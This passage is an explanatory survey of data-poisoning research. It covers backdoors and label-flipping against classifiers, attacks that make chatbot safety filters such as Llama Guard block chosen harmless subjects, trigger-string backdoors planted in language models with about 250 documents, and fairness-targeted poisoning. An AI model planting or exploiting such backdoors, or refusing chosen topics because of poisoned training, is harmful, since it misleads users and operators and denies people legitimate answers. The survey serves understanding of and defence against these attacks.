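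When the attacker knew the whole system, StingRay succeeded in 70% of attempts on an image classifier and 50% on a detector of malicious Android apps. It succeeded in 34% of attempts on a program that predicts which organisations will suffer data breaches, and in only 6% on one that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can write some of the Twitter posts that the exploit predictor partly learns from, but cannot edit the vulnerability databases that supply part of its data. Success against the breach predictor also depended on the attacker's control, falling from 63% when the attacker could influence many of the features that change over time to 5% when that influence was limited.

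Hiding features from the attacker protected the Android detector well. When the attacker knew 20% of the features, 79% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's own copy of the detector, but only 3% succeeded on the real one. With 60% of the features known, the rates were 77% on the copy and 12% on the real detector. Hiding the outer part of each picture barely protected the image classifier, and between 63% and 71% of attacks still succeeded. Shafahi and colleagues doubted how realistic that test was, because the poison had to fill at least an eighth of every batch of training images.

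The Android attack met the requirement for correct labels without much difficulty. Suciu and colleagues built 11,847 altered versions of apps, and VirusTotal still rated 89% of them harmless.

These malware tests tried to get malicious apps past the detector. The researchers also gave the example of an attacker who wants a detector to block a competitor's harmless app. They described the two problems as analogous but expected real attackers to care more about hiding malware. The later "defamation" attack on harmless programs supports the analogy.

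### Triggers that bystanders carry

The image attacks described so far each target a single image, but a backdoor affects every input that contains its trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a symbol printed on a shirt that stops a vision system from detecting the wearer. An attacker could reverse this by putting the symbol in training images labelled "threat", so that the system flags anyone who wears it. If the symbol were a club badge or a charity's logo, members who wore it would be flagged without knowing it was a trigger.

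The attacker would have to choose the trigger carefully. A common logo also appears in harmless training images, which teach the network to ignore the logo. It would appear in the operator's test images too, where a cluster of false alarms might reveal the attack. A rare badge avoids both problems but affects fewer people.

Schwarzschild and colleagues' standard test included two backdoor attacks that keep the labels correct and use a small square patch as the trigger. These attacks had succeeded 86% and 69% of the time under conditions like those of the original papers, but in the standard test neither exceeded 10%, or 3% on networks trained from scratch. Larger patches worked better, which suggests that a small badge seen at a distance would make a poor trigger. An attacker who could also falsify labels would have an easier job. The experiments used small photographs of animals and everyday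 objects, and the researchers added the patches themselves, so the results are weak evidence about face recognition or detectors that search camera images for weapons.

Innocent people can also set off an alarm by passing on something an attacker has altered, even if nobody has poisoned the training data. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes the reverse of an evasion attack, in which slight alterations to harmless images make safety filters classify them as unsafe. An attacker could spread such images on social media, and anyone who then submitted one to a chatbot could have their request blocked.

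### Chatbot filters that block a chosen subject

The clearest evidence that bystanders can set off a planted trigger comes from classifiers that read text. Companies that run chatbots often use a separate classifier to screen for harmful requests and for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the chatbot's safety rules. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so researchers developed a method called Rapid Response. The operator collects jailbreaks that got through, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the classifier on the results. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has adopted this method as one of its safeguards.

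In *Rapid Poison*, researchers got harmless requests labeled "unsafe" into this training data. They retrained Llama Guard 4, a screening model from Meta, on 6,000 examples, half ordinary requests and half variations on jailbreaks. At most 60 of the examples (1%) were poisoned. Without the poisoned examples, the classifier flagged almost none of the requests in the format and subject tests.

| Harmless requests the attacker targeted | Share flagged after poisoning |
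|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Requests in JSON, a format for structured data | 100% |
| Questions on professional law | 98% |
| Questions on econometrics | 96% |
| Questions on international law | 75% |
| Questions on machine learning | 73% |
| Questions on high-school biology | 47% |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% |

(One of the paper's charts gives 95% for ChatGPT.) The damage mostly stayed within the chosen subject. Across the five subject attacks, the classifier flagged an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects. But the econometrics attack spread to related subjects, and poisoning aimed at multiple-choice questions also made the classifier block about a fifth of the same questions in plain text.

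The ChatGPT attack shows how an attacker can limit that spread. The researchers took ordinary requests from the same source as the operator's safe examples and added the word "ChatGPT". The training data then contained similar requests under both labels that differed mainly in whether they included the name. The poisoned classifier flagged 19% of requests that mentioned Claude instead of ChatGPT. When the researchers made the poison from unrelated, artificially written requests, that figure rose to 48%.

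Someone who asks about ChatGPT cannot know that the name is a trigger. The researchers imagine a company using this method to cut off answers about a competitor. A private individual's name might work the same way, but the researchers tested only the names of chatbots.

In the main results, blocking everyone was harder than blocking one subject. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the classifier flagged between 39% and 50% of ordinary requests, depending on the test set. The paper's introduction reports a rate of up to 88% with only 1% poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

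The attacker relies on nobody reading the poisoned examples, because anyone who did would see ordinary law questions labelled as jailbreaks. The researchers also found that the operator could reduce the 98% for law questions to zero by using a different language model, trained to resist manipulation, to write the variations. They expected more determined attackers to get round this. They ran all the tests on their own copy of the system, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a company's live filter.

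An attacker could also poison the chatbot itself. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that makes a language model refuse requests on chosen topics or from chosen groups of users while answering others normally. The attack needs no trigger, so it affects every user in the chosen group from the start. Researchers more often study poisoning that makes a model too permissive. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting poisoned language models, covers four attack goals, including making a model label harmful prompts as safe but not making it block harmless ones.

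### Does more training data dilute the poison?

Language models learn from far more text than a spam filter does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad documents could still make a difference. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained the larger models on much more text.

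The researchers planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size they tested, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with only 100 documents.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular string of characters. In further experiments, the researchers made a model switch from English to German, and made chatbots obey harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether poisoning could make a model flag or block harmless text. The gibberish attack comes closest to that, since anyone who typed the trigger would get a useless answer.

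The figure of 250 may not apply to a trigger that innocent people already use. In SpamBayes, an attacker had to outweigh a word's earlier appearances in legitimate mail. An ordinary name or phrase would likewise appear in many harmless documents in a language model's training data, and in more of them if the training set were larger. The ChatGPT attack overcame this problem in a training set of 6,000 examples, but that result doesn't show how many poisoned examples a much larger set would require.

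It is also unclear how long these backdoors last. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during a model's initial training would survive the later training that turns it into a chatbot or a filter.

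## Can an attack mark one group as dangerous while the system still looks accurate?

The attack that made a chatbot filter block questions on econometrics did little harm to questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this a subpopulation attack because it causes errors on one group of similar inputs and leaves results for the rest almost unchanged. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first formal account of it. When the inputs describe people, the group could be the residents of a district or the members of a profession. The attacker doesn't need a list of the people in the group, because the classifier applies what it has learned about the group to members it has never seen.

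### Measuring damage to a group

The attacker starts with a filter function F, a rule that gives 1 for every input in the chosen group and 0 for every other input. Let f be the classifier trained on the genuine data and f* the one trained on the same data plus the poison. For an input x with true label y:

Target damage = Pr[f*(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

Collateral damage = Pr[f*(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

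Target damage is the rise in error on the group, and collateral damage is the rise in error on everyone else. The attacker wants high target damage and very little collateral damage. If the group makes up a share g of all inputs, overall error rises by g × target damage + (1 − g) × collateral damage. If the group makes up 1 in 200 inputs, raising its error rate by 80 percentage points lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, provided there is no collateral damage.

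These formulas count errors of every kind. Jagielski and colleagues note that the definition extends easily to a class-targeted attack, which makes the model put the group into one class the attacker chooses. *(A)iSpy* (2026) gives the example of making a classifier label green cars as birds. In threat detection, the chosen class would be "threat", and the damage would be the rise in the group's false-alarm rate.

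If there are only two classes and the whole group is harmless, the two versions are the same, because the only possible mistake is a false alarm. They differ if the group includes some real threats. The poisoned classifier then also catches more of those threats, which partly offsets the false alarms in the error count. An operator who tracked only the number of threats caught might think the system had improved.

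### Building the attack

Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add records to the training data but cannot see or change the ones already there. The attacker has a separate collection of similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a group. One way is to match known features, such as a particular combination of education, race and sex. The other is to train a model on the separate collection and let a standard clustering algorithm sort the records by the features that model has learned. The researchers usually made 100 clusters.
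2. The attacker takes records that belong to the group from the separate collection.
3. The attacker gives all of them the same wrong label.
4. The attacker gets them into the training data. The researchers tried doses of half a false record, one, and two for every genuine member of the group.

This is label flipping confined to one group. Apart from their labels, the added records are ordinary, so they don't stand out the way the dictionary spam did. The attack causes few errors outside the group if the classifier can distinguish the group from everyone else and learn the false label only for its members.

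Attacks tend to do more damage when the target group is chosen by clustering rather than by known features, because clustering finds groups that the model already separates. In a test on small photographs, damage to the five worst-hit clusters averaged 18.7 points when the researchers clustered raw pixels and 32.7 points when they clustered features from the network's last layer. An attacker who doesn't care which group is harmed can choose the one the model separates best, but an attacker who wants to harm a particular group is limited by how well the model separates that group.

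### Results on photographs, faces and income records

The paper's introduction reports that 126 poisoned photographs caused 74% error on one cluster in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in several of the single-image attacks. The results table labels the 74 as target damage, which means a rise in error, and lists an average size of 144 for the worst-hit clusters on that network. Both 126 and 144 are about half a per cent of the 25,000 photographs used for training.

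A second test used a network that classifies faces as male or female, trained on 7,000 photographs from the UTKFace collection. Twenty-nine poisoned photographs raised the error on one cluster by 50 percentage points.

The third dataset, UCI Adult, holds census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the average target damage in percentage points.

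| | Half a false record per member | One per member | Two per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known features, worst group | 31.1 | 46.7 | 25.0 |
| Known features, worst five | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| Known features, worst ten | 10.3 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Clusters, worst group | 33.3 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| Clusters, worst five | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Clusters, worst ten | 12.1 | 24.0 | 22.4 |

A bigger dose sometimes did less damage, which the researchers put down to the unpredictable way neural networks train.

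The damage to the worst-hit group is a poor guide to the damage to others. At the highest dose, the averages for the worst five and worst ten clusters imply that the sixth to tenth averaged only about 8 points of damage. If the table ranks all 100 clusters, the other 90 cannot have averaged more than that. Damage fell less steeply from the worst clusters to the next on the larger CIFAR-10 network, where the sixth to tenth averaged about 42 points at one false record per member.

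Picking the worst of many small groups also exaggerates the result, because some will look badly damaged by chance. The face network's accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, who share one category in the dataset, fell from 100% to 60%. These round figures suggest that the test included few people in this group. Its accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. On UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The face network's only input was pixels, so it must have learned something about age and ethnicity without those labels.

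For the five worst-hit clusters in each dataset, average collateral damage ranged from slightly below zero to 2.9 percentage points, and was often about 1.4. That is large for threat detection, although the researchers reasonably call it small. If a system screened a million people and the 1.4 points of extra error were all false alarms, it would flag about 14,000 more innocent people outside the target group. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, damage outside the group accounts for most of the fall in overall accuracy because the group was so small. An attack would go unnoticed in a real detector only if it caused much less collateral damage than was usual in these experiments.

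None of the four tasks was threat detection. The fourth was to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Every class is common in all four datasets, whereas real threats are rare. The results show that a classifier can learn a false rule about one group, but not how many false alarms to expect from a police or border system.

### Less knowledge, or less obvious poison

In most of the tests, the attacker knew the design of the victim's network. The attack was weaker but still worked when Jagielski and colleagues built their clusters with a different network. Target damage on CIFAR-10 fell to between 15 and 17 points for the worst groups, with collateral damage of no more than 2 points.

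Altering the poisoned photographs as well as flipping their labels did more damage when only the network's last layer was retrained. Across ten groups of faces, with one false record per member, label flipping alone caused an average of 8.4 points of damage. A fast method of adjusting the pixels raised that to 15.5 points, and a slow one, which took over five hours per attack, raised it to 38.6. When the whole network was retrained, the fast method did less damage than label flipping alone, and the slow one took too long to finish.

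Attacks on individual images also work better when the targets resemble one another. The researchers tested Witches' Brew, the most successful single-image attack on networks trained from scratch, against sets of 30 photographs. It caused the network to misclassify 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, and 7.2% when they came from anywhere in the same class.

Attacks in later papers drop other requirements. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) adapts a clean-label attack to target a whole species of bird. The attacker has 20 photographs of the species, and the attack is tested on others. An attacker may not need records from the target group. *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) describes an attack that finds the clusters where the group appears and adds mislabelled records of other people from the same clusters. An operator who checked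 only the targeted group's records would miss all the added ones.

### Forty harmless records and 41 false ones

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning methods have no automatic defence. Suppose the data fall into k separate groups and the learner assigns each group a single classification, based only on the labels inside it. For any dataset of n records, by adding at most n/k records, an attacker can reduce the learner's chance of keeping its original classifications to below one half.

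The proof starts with the smallest of the k groups, which contains at most n/k of the n records. The attacker adds a copy of each record in that group with the opposite label, so the learner receives equal numbers of correct and false labels for the group. The data would be the same if the copies were correct and the originals were the poison, so the learner cannot tell from the data which labels are true. Adding one more false record gives the wrong label a majority.

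When groups differ in size, the attacker often needs far fewer false records than the n/k rule gives. If the smallest group makes up a share w of the population, fewer than 2wn false records are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). In the paper's example, with 1,000 records, five groups and a smallest group of 1%, 20 false records are enough more than 99% of the time, compared with 200 under the n/k rule.

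A threat detector might be trained on 100,000 records about drivers, 40 of which form their own cluster and are all labelled harmless. They might belong to nurses who drive home from night shifts by an unusual route. If an attacker adds 41 similar records labelled "threat", about 0.04% of the data, a learner that follows the majority label in each cluster will flag everyone in this one, including nurses who start the job next year.

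Someone with only the records sees a small cluster in which about half the cases are known threats. A real smuggling route would look much the same if some of the smugglers had gone unnoticed. An operator trying to clean up the cluster might remove the 40 genuine records by mistake, as a standard filter did in one demonstration.

The number of false records the attacker needs depends on the alert threshold. If the classifier's score for the cluster is the share of its records labeled "threat", and the cluster already has 40 harmless records, the attacker must add at least 40t/(1 − t) false ones to reach a threshold of t. That is 360 records at a threshold of 0.9 and only five at 0.1. An operator who sets a low threshold to avoid missing threats would therefore make the attack much easier.

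The false records would be easier to find if the training data contained few real threats. At the base rate of one in ten thousand used earlier, 100,000 records would include only ten real threats, so 41 false records would be hard to overlook. They would be harder to find in a training set with thousands of threat examples.

The theorem also makes two strong assumptions, that the groups do not overlap and that the learner treats each one in isolation. If the model lumps the nurses together with 4,000 other harmless drivers, the 41 false labels are about 1% of the combined group and do not change its decisions. Earlier work by Vitaly Feldman shows that several methods make such local decisions, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training records. He suggests that neural networks do so too, though the evidence for that is experimental. In Jagielski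 and colleagues' own tests, no group fell to 0% accuracy even with two false records per genuine member, so real networks do not fit the theoretical model exactly.

The theorem covers only defences that rely on the data alone. Someone who investigated a few of the 81 drivers could find out which labels were true.

### Why some groups are easier to attack

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied what makes a group vulnerable. They used the UCI Adult dataset and defined groups by up to three features, such as occupation, sex and education. Their attacks targeted only people who earned $50,000 or less and tried to make the classifier label them as earning more, so the attacks pushed people in one direction, as a false "threat" label would. They counted an attack as successful when the classifier mislabeled at least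 half of the targeted group.

This gave them 4,338 groups. In 1,602 of them, more than a third, the classifier already made that many mistakes without any poison. For each of the other 2,736, they recorded the size of the smallest successful attack they found, as a fraction of the clean training data.

They used a stronger attack than label flipping, from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020). The attacker first builds a target classifier that makes the desired mistakes. The attacker then trains a new classifier on the current data, searches for the example where the new classifier's penalty most exceeds the target's, adds that example to the data and repeats the process. The attacker can invent any features and labels for the added examples, but must know all the genuine training data.

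Suya and colleagues proved that the poisoned classifier gets steadily closer to the target. After T added examples, the remaining gap is at most:

[R(T) + L(target) − L(clean)] / (γT)

L is each classifier's total penalty on the genuine data, γ is a constant, and under suitable conditions R(T) grows much more slowly than T. The difference between the two penalties measures how badly the target classifier fits the genuine data. If this difference is large, then under the formula the attack may need many more poisoned examples to close the gap.

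Rose and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. A group was easy to attack when some classifier could get it wrong and still fit the rest of the data nearly as well as before. The group's size and the classifier's original accuracy and penalty on it were poor predictors of how easy the attack would be. In one artificial dataset, two groups were about the same size and about equally far from the classifier's boundary, and the classifier got both entirely right, yet attacking one took twice as many poisoned examples as attacking the other. Moving the boundary past the harder group meant getting more of its neighbours wrong, so more poisoned examples were needed to outweigh those neighbours' correct labels.

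It is hard to tell from a description which groups are at risk. Two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size, and the classifier had originally judged both correctly. Those recorded as "not in family" had a score of 0.07, so the attack needed about 1,100 added records. Those recorded as "unmarried" had a score of 0.02, so it needed only about 300.

Among groups of similar size that the classifier originally got right, attacks tended to be easier when more of the people with the same characteristics actually earned over $50,000. But even groups with similar proportions of high earners varied a lot in how easy they were to attack. By analogy, a group would tend to be easier to mark as dangerous if many similar people already had "threat" labels, whether those labels were accurate or came from heavier policing.

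These attacks needed many more poisoned records than the 41 in the example. Rose and colleagues used a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a single flat boundary and cannot easily make an exception for one small group. This gives small groups some protection, at least when they are surrounded by correctly labeled people.

### Larger models and very small groups

Models with more adjustable parameters can learn more exceptions. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes them easier to poison. They ran 1,626 attacks on models of different sizes, using income records from UCI Adult, photographs of celebrities and a collection of internet comments. Their attacker changes the labels of existing records, which requires more access than adding new ones. At most, the attacker flips two-thirds of a group's labels in the income records and comments,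 and four-fifths in the photographs.

The comment data comes closest to threat detection, because the task is to flag toxic comments. At the highest dose, the attacker relabeled as toxic about 209 of the 314 harmless comments in a group tagged "buddhist", less than 0.1% of the 269,037 training comments. Damage to the group averaged 48 points across four language models, ranging from 2 points for the smallest, BERT Tiny, to 82 for the larger BERT Medium. The same false labels could therefore barely affect one filter but make another flag most harmless comments about Buddhism.

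When two-thirds of a group's labels were flipped, the attack damaged the largest models more on average than the smallest in all three datasets. The gap was widest for medium-sized groups. For large groups, the poisoned data made up enough of the training set to cause errors in every model.

The smallest groups were hard to attack. Average damage was about 4 points for the comments and 9 for the celebrity photographs, even at high doses. A group of 40 would be among the smallest in the comment data, so this is evidence that the 40-record example doesn't apply to every group a person might name. Gupta and colleagues think the models failed to extend the false label to the rest of the group. The models may have memorised the poisoned examples individually instead of learning a rule about the group. The 40-record example only works for a group that the model treats as a unit.

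Gupta and colleagues extended the impossibility argument from the smallest group to any group. If an attacker flips more than half of a group's labels, a learner that gives every member the same verdict must get that verdict wrong. They expect models that treat members similarly but not identically to be vulnerable too, but their proof covers only identical treatment.

Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups are easier to poison, while Rose and colleagues found no link with size, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues scaled the poison to the group's size, so larger groups received more of it, while Rose and colleagues measured how much poison each group needed. The studies also used different kinds of model.

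Damage also seemed to depend on how explicitly the data record group membership. Gupta and colleagues saw the most damage on UCI Adult, where race, sex and education are columns, and less on the photographs, where the model has to infer age or hair colour. If that is the reason, police databases with fields for address or ethnicity would be more vulnerable than cameras, but these studies tested neither.

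### Chest X-rays and misleading test scores

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find signs of pneumonia in a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays, after relabelling between 5% and 100% of the positive cases in one age or sex group as healthy. The network began to miss pneumonia in that group, but its overall performance changed little. These errors are the opposite of false alarms, and the researchers did not try relabelling healthy patients as ill.

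The damage persisted when the network was tested on two other X-ray collections. It spread to similar patients too, so an attack aimed at those aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60.

The harm did not show up in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of how reliably a classifier gives sick patients higher scores than healthy ones, whatever the threshold. After the researchers flipped 75% of the positive labels for patients aged 20 or under, AUROC for that group did not change significantly, but the share of pneumonia cases missed rose significantly. The attack probably lowered the whole group's scores together, which would keep their order much the same while moving more sick patients below the threshold. An attack that raised a group's scores could cause false alarms in the same way.

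Comparing miss rates between groups would not always reveal the attack either. Before the attack, the network missed fewer cases among these young patients than among patients overall. With half of their positive labels flipped, their miss rate was still 4 points below the overall rate, and with three-quarters flipped it was 5 points above. An attacker who flipped a fraction between those two could have harmed the young patients while making their miss rate equal to the overall rate.

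## Do fairness rules protect a group from poisoning, or expose it?

An obvious precaution against attacks like the one on the X-ray classifier is to compare a classifier's results for different groups using standard fairness measures. An operator can use such a measure as a check, calculating the gap between two groups, which can reveal an attack. An operator can also use it as a constraint, training the classifier to keep the gap below a set limit, but this can make an attack more damaging.

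### Two measures of the gap

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, define two measures that recur in this research. For a threat detector and two groups, A and B, they are:

Statistical parity difference = |Pr[flagged | A] − Pr[flagged | B]|

Equalised odds difference = the larger of |Pr[flagged | harmless, A] − Pr[flagged | harmless, B]| and |Pr[flagged | threat, A] − Pr[flagged | threat, B]|

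Statistical parity compares how often the detector flags each group, whether or not those flagged are threats. Equalised odds compares the groups' false-alarm rates and the shares of threats caught in each group, and uses the larger of the two gaps.

In the invented example below, poisoning raises group B's false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% and changes nothing else.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
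|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless people | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless people flagged | 100 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 200 (20%) |
| Real threats | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Real threats caught | 90 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 1.9% | 1.9% | 20.7% |

The attack raises the statistical parity difference from zero to 18.8 percentage points and the equalised odds difference from zero to 19 points, while overall accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 97.2%.

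The two measures nearly agree here because almost everyone is harmless. They can disagree when one group really contains more threats. If group B had 100 threats instead of ten, a detector with the same error rates for both groups would flag 9.1% of B and 1.9% of A. The equalised odds difference would be zero, but the statistical parity difference would be 7.2 points.

Equalised odds is unreliable when a group contains few threats. In the example, missing one more of group B's ten threats would lower the share caught by 10 percentage points, and an operator could easily mistake that for an attack. Neither measure would detect poisoning that raised false alarms equally in both groups. Both could also miss damage to people the operator has not defined as a group, such as the night-shift nurses in the earlier example.

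### Attacks that aim to widen the gap

Much of the research uses records connected with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reporters collected the records to test the tool for bias, as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the records cover defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 and track their later arrests until March 2016. In the poisoning studies, researchers attacked their own models, not COMPAS itself. They trained these models on ProPublica's records, usually to predict whether a person would be rearrested within two years, so rearrest is the "danger" label.

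Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack to lower the share of one group that receives a favourable outcome relative to the share of another. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", the ratio of those shares should be at least 0.8. The rule would be a weak safeguard for a threat detector. In the invented example, the detector clears 98.1% of group A and, after the poisoning, 79.3% of group B. The ratio is 0.81, so the detector would pass even though group B's false-alarm rate is 20 times group A's.

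To make the poison, the attacker picks a random record and reverses its label. The attacker then adjusts the record's other values in small steps, keeping them within the range found in the real data, and at each step works out how the retrained model would treat the two groups in a separate set of records. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker knows the model and all its training data. In the weaker version, the attacker has only similar data and prepares the poison on a substitute model.

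Solans and colleagues tested the attack on 6,167 COMPAS records and present the results mainly as charts. Both versions widened the gap and had a smaller effect on accuracy. Above about 20% poison, the weaker version became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy enough for an operator to notice. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected the gap much less. Poison prepared on logistic regression worked well on several other kinds of model, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests.

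On the COMPAS records, the attack generally increased "false negatives" in the disadvantaged group. The paper treats the favourable outcome as positive, so these should be people the model wrongly predicted would be rearrested. In threat detection, they would be false alarms. But on artificial data that error became less common, and the gap widened because the model gave more undeserved favourable outcomes to the advantaged group. A wider gap therefore doesn't always mean the classifier flags more innocent people.

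Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed two further methods. In the influence attack, the attacker searches for poison that maximises:

ordinary error + λ · (1/N) Σ (z − z̄) d(x)

Here z records a person's group, z̄ is its average, and d(x) is the person's distance from the classifier's boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The sum grows as the model moves the two groups to opposite sides of the boundary. A larger λ puts more weight on unfairness and less on ordinary error. The attacker needs the training data and a working copy of the model to run the search.

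The anchoring attack needs no such search. To get more of a group flagged, the attacker picks a member labelled "harmless" and adds records with the same details and the opposite label. The attacker does the reverse for the advantaged group. In a variant, the attacker picks the person with the largest number of similar neighbours, so that the false labels affect more people.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on COMPAS records, German credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected trait. They added poisoned records equal to between 10% and 100% of the genuine data. In their charts, the influence attack widened the gaps between men and women most, while anchoring usually did less damage to accuracy. They suggest that someone might poison a government agency's model to make it look unfair and discredit it. Such an attacker would want an audit to find the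 gap.

Other researchers had mixed success in repeating this work. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the original paper alone. Using its code and many assumptions of their own, they supported three of its five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a paper of the same title, confirmed most of the original claims and published a list of corrections.

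### A large gap at a large cost

Chan and Tong tried to push the model towards the most unfair result possible, in which it ignores everything about people except their group. Their attacker has the training data and a substitute model. The attacker finds real records where the substitute does not yet follow this pattern, copies them with labels that fit the pattern, retrains the substitute and repeats. Chan and Tong proved that enough poison of a suitable kind always produces this result for naive Bayes, a simple method.

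They compared their attack with anchoring on 5,771 COMPAS records, again using gender. The table gives the changes in percentage points for logistic regression when the attacker adds as many poisoned records as there are genuine ones. For each attack, they generated 100 candidate sets of poisoned records, then chose one based on its results on separate data.

| | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equalised odds difference |
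|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, set chosen for accuracy | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |
| Random anchoring, set chosen for unfairness | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| Anchoring on people with many neighbours | −2.8 | +19.5 | +36.7 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |

Chan and Tong describe their attack as stealthy and say it works with a small share of poison. But in this test half the training data were poisoned, and accuracy fell by 28 points, which would be hard to miss. Some loss is unavoidable on these records, because a classifier that went by group alone would be right about only 51% of the people, according to the paper's counts.

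The anchoring attack is more worrying for an operator who checks only accuracy, because it widened the equalised odds gap by 34 points and barely reduced accuracy. However, it also needed as many poisoned records as genuine ones. It failed on a decision tree, where it slightly narrowed both gaps. Chan and Tong's attack widened them by 77.5 points on that model and cut accuracy by 31 points.

Chan and Tong treat 1 as the favourable label, so 0 should mean rearrest in the COMPAS test. At the extreme, the model would predict that everyone in the disadvantaged group will be rearrested and that nobody in the other group will be. Chan and Tong left testing models trained under a fairness constraint for future work.

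### Why a constraint can help the attacker

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that models with a limit on the equalised odds gap were easier to poison than models without one, and that stricter limits generally made the damage worse.

This is because ordinary training counts every record equally, while equalised odds compares error rates between subgroups of very different sizes. In a subgroup of n records, one extra mistake changes the error rate by about 1/n. Chang and colleagues' clean COMPAS data held about 2,111 records. The smallest subgroup, people in the smaller racial group with a positive label, had about 152, while the matching subgroup in the larger racial group had about 671. One extra mistake therefore changed the error rate more than four times as much in the smallest subgroup as in the matching one.

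In the invented example, an attacker could add records of ten people from group B who look harmless but are labeled "threat". Without a constraint, the detector can ignore these records, since they are less than 0.1% of the data. But group B now appears to have 20 threats, of which the detector catches nine, so its apparent detection rate is 45% in group B, against 90% in group A. A constrained detector has to close that gap. It can flag people like the ten added ones, which causes false alarms for harmless members of group B, or it can miss about half the threats in group A.

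Chang and colleagues gave their attacker the clean data, the model's design and the fairness limit. The attacker could only choose people from a pool of real records. It picked one record at a time, preferring those that the current model got badly wrong and that would widen the fairness gap most if the attacker added many copies. In the milder version, the attacker could not change labels, so every added record could be correct.

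The table shows results for that milder version on COMPAS, with poison equal to 10% of the clean data. The gap is the equalised odds difference on new, clean records.

| | No limit | Gap limited to 10 points | Gap limited to 1 point | No gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poison | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy with poison | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| Gap without poison | 21 points | 11 points | 6 points | 7 points |
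| Gap with poison | 26 points | 29 points | 37 points | 53 points |

The constraints reduced the gap as intended when the training data was clean, but when it was poisoned, every constrained model was less accurate and less fair on new people than the unconstrained model. The constraints still applied to the training data, but that data no longer resembled the people the model would judge.

Most of the chosen records belonged to the smallest subgroup. If all roughly 211 poisoned records had gone into that subgroup, they would have outnumbered its genuine records. The unconstrained model got nearly all the poisoned records wrong, which shows that it learned little from them. The model with a 1-point limit got about 20% of them right, and about 40% when the researchers doubled the dose.

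The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. Chang and colleagues first removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify, because a model trained on the full set was right only 66.6% of the time. The removed records went into the attacker's pool and made up about four-fifths of it. Choosing hard records at random did much less damage, so the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the system as well as a supply of unusual people.

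The effect was also smaller on a second dataset, the UCI Adult income records. With correctly labelled poison, accuracy under the 1-point limit fell from 93.8% to 92.2%. When the attacker could also reverse labels, accuracy fell to 80.9%, compared with 89.3% for the model with no constraint. Always guessing the more common income class would have been 81% accurate.

Some of the extra damage fell on the majority. Poisoning reduced accuracy more for the minority in unconstrained models, but more for the majority in constrained ones, because the constraint pushed the groups' error rates together. Chang and colleagues did not separate false alarms from missed cases in these results, so the experiment shows that a constraint can make poisoning more damaging, but not how many more innocent people a constrained detector would flag.

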